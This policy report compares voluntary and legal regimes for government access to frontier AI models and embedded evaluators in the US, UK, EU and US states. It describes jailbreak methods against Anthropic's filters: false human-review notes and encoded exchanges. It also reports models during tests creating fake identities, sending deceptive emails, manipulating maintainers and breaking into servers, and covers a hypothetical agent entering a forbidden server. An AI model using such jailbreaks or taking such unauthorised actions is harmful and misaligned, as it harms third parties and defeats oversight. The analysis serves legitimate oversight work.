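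CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. If they all followed the first memoranda, it averaged about two a month. NIST doesn't say how many involved each developer, how many took place before release, or how often a finding changed a company's plans. The total shows that companies continue to take part, but it doesn't reveal much about what they withhold. The supply of models with reduced safeguards is better evidence of trust, because these are the versions a company would least want leaked. The provision for classified testing also benefits developers, since officials can draw on knowledge of real attacks that a company couldn't get elsewhere.

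The contact is the most clearly documented of the three elements of a standing arrangement in the public record, at least on the government's side, where CAISI has that role. NIST doesn't say whether the companies have appointed counterparts. It says the agreements support information-sharing, but mentions no deadlines or list of events to report, so outsiders can't tell whether continuous disclosure exists. The right to examine is the least clearly documented. NIST says the agreements "enable" evaluations before and after release, which could mean that CAISI may start one whenever it chooses, or only that it may test what a developer offers.

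### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June order grew out of a draft that the White House abruptly shelved in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The two texts were nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The June order cut access from 90 days to 30, where some industry officials had pushed for 14, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

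Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the process and develop the classified benchmark, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the benchmark's threshold.

The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which get it early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

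Under the order, the 30-day period for government access ends when the trusted partners receive the model, though news reports often describe it as ending at public release. If a developer planned to give partners the model on 1 March 2027 and release it publicly on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days of access and still take part. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, just over the 20 in the EU's code of practice. The 14 days that some in industry wanted would have contained 10 business days.

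The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the order's definition, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The White House's assurance against licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and the order leaves intact any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The export controls on Anthropic's models could therefore exist alongside the assurance. Under another standard clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked couldn't sue over the order's promise of "appropriate" protection and would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

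### What people know about the framework

An official told CBS News that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and arranged a meeting with companies for 4 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Outsiders know about the terms mainly from unnamed sources, so the details below may be incomplete.

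According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework explicitly states that it isn't intended to restrict open models after their release. Axios' sources said it doesn't clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. One person told Axios in September that the government in effect expects developers to know when they are building a frontier model. This relies almost entirely on trust, which might work with an experienced developer that wants to take part, but two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

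The framework calls for high-security storage during the review and detailed logs of who opens the models. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own staff, which would restrict internal deployment while the government tests. The phrase could equally refer to government staff, since the order offers developers protection against insider risk as one of its terms. Limiting officials' access would be an ordinary security measure, but pausing internal use would go well beyond anything else in the scheme.

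Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This fits poorly with the order's wording, which lets developers approach the government about models still under development. Late submission lets evaluators test nearly the same product that customers will use, but it gives up the early warning that a standing arrangement is meant to provide.

The framework may also make it less clear whom companies should contact. Various administration officials will carry out the review, rather than a single office, and Axios' sources said in September that companies still didn't know how to engage the government or who would see their models. This should particularly worry supporters of the trust-based approach, because an engineer is more likely to call an evaluator she has worked with on three earlier models than a committee whose members she can't name.

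Companies helped to write the rules by sending back changes to a draft that officials had shared. Supporters can fairly argue that companies are more likely to honour terms they helped to shape. The same process may also explain why the final version contained no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. There could still be a confidential duty to tell the government about such incidents, but Axios' sources didn't describe one.

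### The White House accord of 29 September

The accord that President Trump signed with six technology executives relies even more on the companies. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), although Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's testing in May.

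Each signatory promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any failures. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems.

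These promises cover more of a model's life cycle than a pre-release test does, including the training stage, which the framework seems to neglect. However, the information ends up with the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives a government evaluator a report, a contact or a right to inspect. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

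Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement, enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules but a public agency approves them and can punish breaches. The accord relies on self-regulation but lacks this enforcement. It could become more useful if companies agreed to send the auditor's findings to CAISSI, which would then have independent evidence to compare with the companies' own reports.

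Even a voluntary accord carries some legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company could therefore have a good legal reason to share less with its rivals than the accord implies, though it could still report privately to an agency.

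### What British access has produced

AISI offers better evidence for the voluntary approach than the American framework does, because more of its results are public. It also has about eight times CAISSI's annual budget, so it can make fuller use of the access it gets. Although it cannot compel developers to cooperate, it obtained the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor for its 2025 tests. An evaluator who can read that reasoning can see why a harmful request got through and design the next attack around that weakness. A patient adversary would need much longer trial and error to do the same.

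The clearest results come from joint testing with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that in September 2025 both companies described security improvements they had made because of this testing. OpenAI's included its one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic wrote that government testers had got past an early version of its filters by adding false notes saying that a human had already reviewed the exchange. The testers also built a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards on many requests, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the filters didn't recognise them. Anthropic judged that a patch for that one method would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguards.

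Anthropic's work with the testers supports the claim that evaluators need help from the developer's engineers. Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its system, from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on how the safeguards worked, and stayed in regular contact during testing. A tester could then find a vulnerability, discuss it with the people who had built the filter, and attack the repaired version. A regulator making a formal demand might have obtained the same models, but it would have had more trouble getting engineers to discuss them this way.

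The companies chose what to publish, though, and they published after fixing the flaws. Admitting that an outsider defeated your safeguards is embarrassing, which makes the accounts more credible, but a flaw is easier to disclose once it is fixed. Both sides also wanted these flaws fixed, so the cases are weaker evidence of how a company would treat findings that would delay a profitable release or reveal an incident it would rather handle alone. Access can also lapse between versions, as AISI reportedly found with Mythos 5.1.

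### Reasons to keep government access narrow

Some people who accept voluntary testing still want to give the government as little access as possible. They might allow a short test of a nearly finished model, limited to national security risks and run on the company's own servers. They would resist handing over weights, early checkpoints and internal records.

Developers' first concern is usually theft. A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights would save a rival or a foreign government a great deal of money, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. A copy with reduced safeguards is worse, because whoever steals it doesn't have to get around the model's refusals. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* points out that the June order promises protection but leaves the specifics, including those for weights and trade secrets,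 to its implementation.

Evaluators can also cause harm without losing anything. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Nolan reports. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate maintainers of real software. AISI said the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The tests are still a strong argument for caution, because perhaps the most experienced evaluator in this field failed to contain them.

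The best reply is to control how evaluators work with the model. If the weights stay on the developer's hardware, a leak at the agency exposes test results but not the model. Containment needs separate rules, such as an isolated network and someone with the authority to stop the test. AISI has begun to build network controls and real-time monitoring. Developers have had similar accidents in their own tests, so keeping the government out would not remove the danger. An outside evaluator may also catch a flaw in the company's containment that its staff no longer notice.

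Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an official who reads how a model works keeps that knowledge. Officials from several agencies may see such material, and some may later work for a competitor. The law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a company would struggle to prove that a former official's idea came from its files. A narrow arrangement can reduce this risk without hiding safety information. An examiner investigating a break-in needs the agent's logs and permissions, but seldom needs the training methods. The industry's case for withholding training methods is therefore much stronger than its case for withholding incident records, and an agreement should treat the two separately.

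Companies may also fear that a government will use the scheme against those it dislikes. The White House fact sheet says that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but the order gives the government a part in choosing the trusted partners. A bank or security firm that gets a powerful model weeks early can find and repair its own weaknesses before its competitors can fix theirs, so being chosen has commercial value. Officials could favour their friends, or leave out the customers of a developer that had annoyed them. The developer would also struggle to prove unequal treatment over which models count as covered, because the threshold is classified.

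Anthropic's experience gives this fear some basis. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", as Tom's Hardware reports. The following month, officials pushed out a new CAISI director after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. The June export controls also applied to Anthropic's models. The models' security may be the only reason, but an outsider can't easily rule out the dispute with the Pentagon as a factor.

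Even so, Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI during the dispute. The company may have valued the technical work enough to keep it separate from its fight with the Pentagon, or it may have decided it didn't want to risk a second fight with the government. Narrower access would do little to ease this worry, because the Pentagon didn't need to test a model to punish the company. Published criteria for choosing partners and a purchasing clause like the one in the Google DeepMind memorandum would probably protect developers more than a shorter review.

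The remaining objection is that a voluntary scheme can turn into a licence requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that the order, though voluntary in form, creates significant institutions, including the NSA's benchmark and a government-managed review period. Mondaq's analysis adds that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers and those that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved, even though no law requires a review.

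Supporters can reply that the order states it does not authorise licensing, and that the cut from 90 days to 30 shows government giving way to industry. Neither fact fully answers Thierer, because customers and insurers could make the review a condition of doing business without any official asking them to, and a later president could replace the order with a stricter one.

According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wrote that the United States still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. He added that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. If he is right, keeping the scheme informal does little to protect developers from an overbearing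 government. A statute could cap the length of a review, limit what officials may do with the results and let a company appeal. Those who most fear a hidden licence might gain more from such a law than from another voluntary agreement.

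## The case for legal duties to disclose and legal powers to examine

Rasser's complaint about the missing statute was mostly on the developers' behalf. The more common argument for a statute concerns the agency's position. A developer that can withdraw at any time decides what the agency sees. An evaluator who wants the logs of an embarrassing incident has to consider whether asking for them will make the company less willing to hand over its next model. She may decide not to ask, and nobody outside will know. If the law requires the company to provide the logs, she can ask without risking the rest of the relationship.

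A law also covers developers that would never volunteer. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so an agency that tests only volunteers may form too favorable a view of the industry. A legal duty can also help employees who already want to report. A safety lead who wants to tell the agency about a strange test result can easily lose the argument to a colleague with a release date to meet, but she has a stronger case if the law requires the report and the company could be fined for withholding it.

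These arguments support both a duty to disclose and a power to examine, but a legislature can create the duty without the power, as California has done.

### Developers that want a law

Some developers hold this view. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and company policies. It is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The paper proposes a law that would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. CAISI would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend fixes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but CAISI could not stop the release. If CAISI missed a deadline in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

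That deadline could undo much of the mandate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's paper, concludes that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Up to May 2026, CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month. If five developers each released eight covered versions a year, an agency working at that pace would finish 24 of the 40 evaluations, and the companies could release the other 16 versions without a completed test. A developer could also use up the time allowed for testing by delivering a model without its documentation. A statute could prevent this by starting the clock only when the evaluators have a working model and the documents they need.

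OpenAI accepts that tests triggered by a release may not show governments enough, so it also proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI has certified, with the findings going to CAISI. The first assessments would cover powerful models in internal use, the security of the company's models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. This part of the proposal comes closest to a standing arrangement. The proposed duty to report incidents is narrower. It covers "deployed models", which the paper doesn't define. If the phrase means models that customers can use, a developer would have no duty to report an agent that escaped during internal testing, and CAISI would hear of it only if an assessor found it.

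The paper calls for "enforceable consequences" without saying how large they should be. It is more specific about purchasing, and proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would give the American government a sanction stronger than withdrawing its goodwill but weaker than export controls.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the proposal reasonable, in comments that appear in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026). Ball argued that the way to keep the tests from becoming a licensing regime is to leave them to a civilian agency working mostly outside classified settings. He saw a greater risk of licensing in the order's classified process, even though the order is voluntary. Eight days later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology,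 it proposed a testing regime like the US aviation regulator's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

OpenAI has since repeated that the United States needs mandatory, capability-based national regulation. Its proposal has an obvious attraction for the company, though, because it asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. But a bill could easily override the state laws immediately and leave CAISI's funding for later. Developers would then have fewer legal duties than they do now, possibly for years.

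### Whether a law would favour large companies

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because their smaller rivals can't afford it. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 1.2% for one that earns $500 million. The larger company probably also has the secure computers and cleared staff that government testing may need.

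The state laws deal with this through thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only a "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must make the fuller set of disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has replaced a threshold based on computing power with the same revenue threshold.

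These thresholds spare small companies but reduce safety somewhat, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The California legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The act requires every frontier developer in California to report critical incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones, so a developer with revenue of $400 million faces no fine under the act if it fails to report.

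A voluntary system isn't obviously better for newcomers. Smaller developers already complain about the unpublished White House framework, and a company with contacts in government is better placed to find out what it contains. A published threshold and a fixed deadline would at least be the same for everyone. If the cost of testing is the main problem, the government could pay for it, as it largely does when CAISI runs the tests.

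### The EU's powers

The EU has the fullest set of legal powers over frontier developers, starting with a requirement to give notice that a model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the AI Act's provision on notification, covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will.

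A developer can usually calculate the computing needed for a training run before it starts. In the fourteen-week example, training began on 4 January 2027. If the plan already showed that the run would pass the threshold, the notice was due by 18 January, the day before a checkpoint reached the agreed cyber score. The notice only has to show that the model meets the legal condition, so it would not have mentioned the model's cyber skills. But the AI Office would have learned that there was a model to ask about, which an agency otherwise struggles to find out. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

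The act's weak point is that it excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The European Commission tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a company that plans to sell its model is expected to notify the Commission before launch. A company that trains a model purely for its own research has a better argument that it has no duties under the act.

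The act also creates a point of contact. Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why, which would be a useful warning. But the article doesn't give the representative access to incident logs or authority over engineers, so in a fast-moving incident the representative may know little more than the agency does.

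### The code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Commission has published a template for doing so, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets the detailed terms. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

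The company must update this report when it has reason to think that the explanation no longer holds. If a planned change would have this effect, the company must finish the update before customers get the changed model. This would apply to a developer that relaxes an important filter in September to please paying customers. The most capable models also need a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Six months is a long time, since a developer may have replaced the model by then.

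The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This staging lets a company send a short first notice and fill in the details later.

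Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

### From dialogue to fines

When the reports leave doubts, the AI Office normally starts with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission calls these "a first tool of choice" and had been holding them for a year before its enforcement powers began. The next step is a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the act obliges a company to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The company's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for an incomplete or misleading answer.

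The Commission also has a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the developer. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These businesses may notice changes in the model's behaviour before officials do.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if the information it has obtained doesn't settle whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office has more discretion than an agency that needs the company's consent, but it can't open an examination without giving a reason.

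The European Commission can then demand broad access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July, lists model weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs the model. Access may include every level that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests. Another article provides for sharing information in real time, which could provide a legal basis for the continuous feed that a standing arrangement would need.

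The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the test questions but may remove a way to catch accidents. AISI's models took unauthorised actions against real people during its tests in July 2026, and a developer watching the logs might have noticed such actions sooner than the evaluators did. The regulation allows the restriction only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, so the Commission and the developer could presumably agree on an emergency monitor that doesn't reveal the questions.

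The two articles and the regulation don't mention private interviews with staff or a duty to preserve logs from the agency's first contact. A developer could lose or deliberately delete records between the first dialogue and the formal decision. The regulation lets the Commission hire outside experts, but the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Since many experienced testers have worked for developers, the Commission may find it hard to hire people who are both skilled and clearly independent.

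The European Commission has intermediate powers that the American system lacks. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer, after an evaluation, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a commitment from the developer and make it legally binding. In an urgent case, if it finds an apparent breach of the act, it can keep a model off the market before opening full proceedings.

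Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the provision on fines, lists refusal of access as a separate ground. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for denying its evaluators access without proving that the model is dangerous, which it could hardly do without access. It has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, usually up to a total of ten years. A company that hides an incident in 2027 could still be fined in the 2030s. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

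### California, New York and Illinois

California requires a good deal of disclosure but gives the state no power to examine a model. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. These summaries are a form of continuous disclosure and cover internal use, which tests before release tend to miss.

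Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, but only if death or injury results, so a developer would apparently not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. Finally, it covers cases where a model, outside a test of that behaviour, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

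The office can review what it receives but cannot demand a model, logs or interviews. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosures, according to a California Legislature analysis. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited", which seems fair.

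The act's whistleblower protection partly makes up for the missing power to examine. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting its violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee can thus reveal an omission that no official would have known to look for. But the protection does not cover other staff, and the legislature removed contractors from it.

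New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of "determining that an incident occurred" (Greek News USA, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). As in California, the penalties apply to large developers, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

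A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will "assess" large developers. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to inspect a company, but assessing a company's procedures is different from testing its models. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act includes a section on rulemaking, which the state may be able to use to ask developers for more without passing another law.

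Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California nearly had something similar, as a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes annual audits from 2030. Such audits add to self-reporting because an auditor can read files that the state never sees. However, they typically check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass by following it.

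| Law | Who must disclose | What, and by when | To whom | May the agency examine the model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's existence, within two weeks; under the code, a model report by market launch and serious incidents in 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Yes, on stated grounds | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
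| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | No | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety protocols; incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | The public for protocols, the state for incidents | The new office "will assess" developers; no announced power to test models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

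### Federal pre-emption

The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade the state to back down. Congress could override state laws directly, and a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, contains pre-emption measures. Those measures worried some readers, although Zvi mostly saw complaints about the people who raised concerns.

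SB 53 already allows for federal rules. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore perhaps argue that the confidentiality terms of its voluntary federal testing agreement override its mandatory duty to tell California about an incident covered by that agreement.

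### The February break-in under these laws

The fourteen-week example shows how much the definitions matter. The agent used a password it had found in a file to enter a server without permission, and engineers noticed the next morning, on 19 February. In California, the developer would probably owe no incident report. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and using the password isn't clearly a way of deceiving the developer. The act also doesn't require a report when a checkpoint crosses a capability threshold, as one did here in January. If the company files its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, the state might get a few sentences about the model on 31 March, six days before release.

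Those sentences would go to an office that cannot test the model. The act lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The federal evaluator, which has the skill to follow up on the summaries, might never see them.

New York's 72-hour deadline might not bring an earlier report than California's 15-day deadline, even for an incident that clearly qualifies. California's period would run from discovery and end on 6 March. New York's would start when the company determined that an incident had occurred. If its lawyers took until 12 March to determine that, the report would be due on 15 March.

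The EU would do better, though not as well as you would expect from its powers. The AI Office would know about the model from January and could ask for the company's test results. The break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, in which case the company would have to report it by 24 February. But the company could reply that the breach wasn't serious or that the model wasn't yet on the market. The office would then have to open a dialogue or prepare a reasoned request while the release date approached.

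### Defensive reports and unrecognised dangers

Supporters of voluntary arrangements expect lawyers to take over any report that the law compels. California's SB 53 gives lawyers some reason to. The state's reporting form must ask why an incident qualifies as critical, so a company has to state in writing that its model caused or threatened something very serious. A cautious lawyer will look hard for a reading of the definition under which no report is due. A developer that later learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

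There is hardly any public evidence yet on how candid these reports are. California's first public summary of them, due in January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. The European Commission's account of a year of compliance dialogues suggests that companies will keep talking informally even when fines are on the way, but the Commission has not said how much it learned.

Vague definitions may be harder to fix than lawyers' caution. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. AI systems change faster than power stations, so a definition that takes four years to write may be outdated by the time it is finished.

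A legal duty also can't make an agency understand what it receives. Suppose a quarterly summary states that a model solved 45% of a set of cyber tasks and that the risk remains moderate. A specialist would ask which tools the model had and how many attempts it got, since either could change the score a lot. An official who normally plans for earthquakes and wildfires might reasonably file the summary without asking. The office would have plenty of time to read the summaries, since five developers reporting every quarter would produce only 20 a year. But it would find it hard to know which sentences to question, and it can't run the tasks itself to check.

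Even the EU's powers depend on someone recognising a danger. In the fourteen-week example, the engineers on duty had filed the agent's two earlier attempts as software bugs. If the AI Office had asked for every incident report from February, the company could have answered in full and in good faith without mentioning either attempt.

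## The case for evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator could have read those two bug tickets the morning after the engineers filed them. Reading the day's tickets would have been part of her job, so she wouldn't have needed a specific reason to look, and she might have recognised that an agent had tried to enter a forbidden server. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. Supporters hope they will find incidents like this one because they can see information that the developer didn't think worth reporting.

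Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many dangers depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The behaviour arose long before the final version of the model, which is the one outsiders usually test. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the example is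 a good one.

### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also hopes that companies will agree on common standards more easily if someone can verify that the others are following them.

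Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical terms. Evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

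Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea and promised to give outside evaluators the same employee-like access at his company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

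### What Anthropic has allowed

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

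Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has such business with Anthropic, and it could lose money if a report frightened Claude's customers.

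The arrangement with METR, the non-profit evaluator, comes much closer to what Amodei described. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions in the negotiations.

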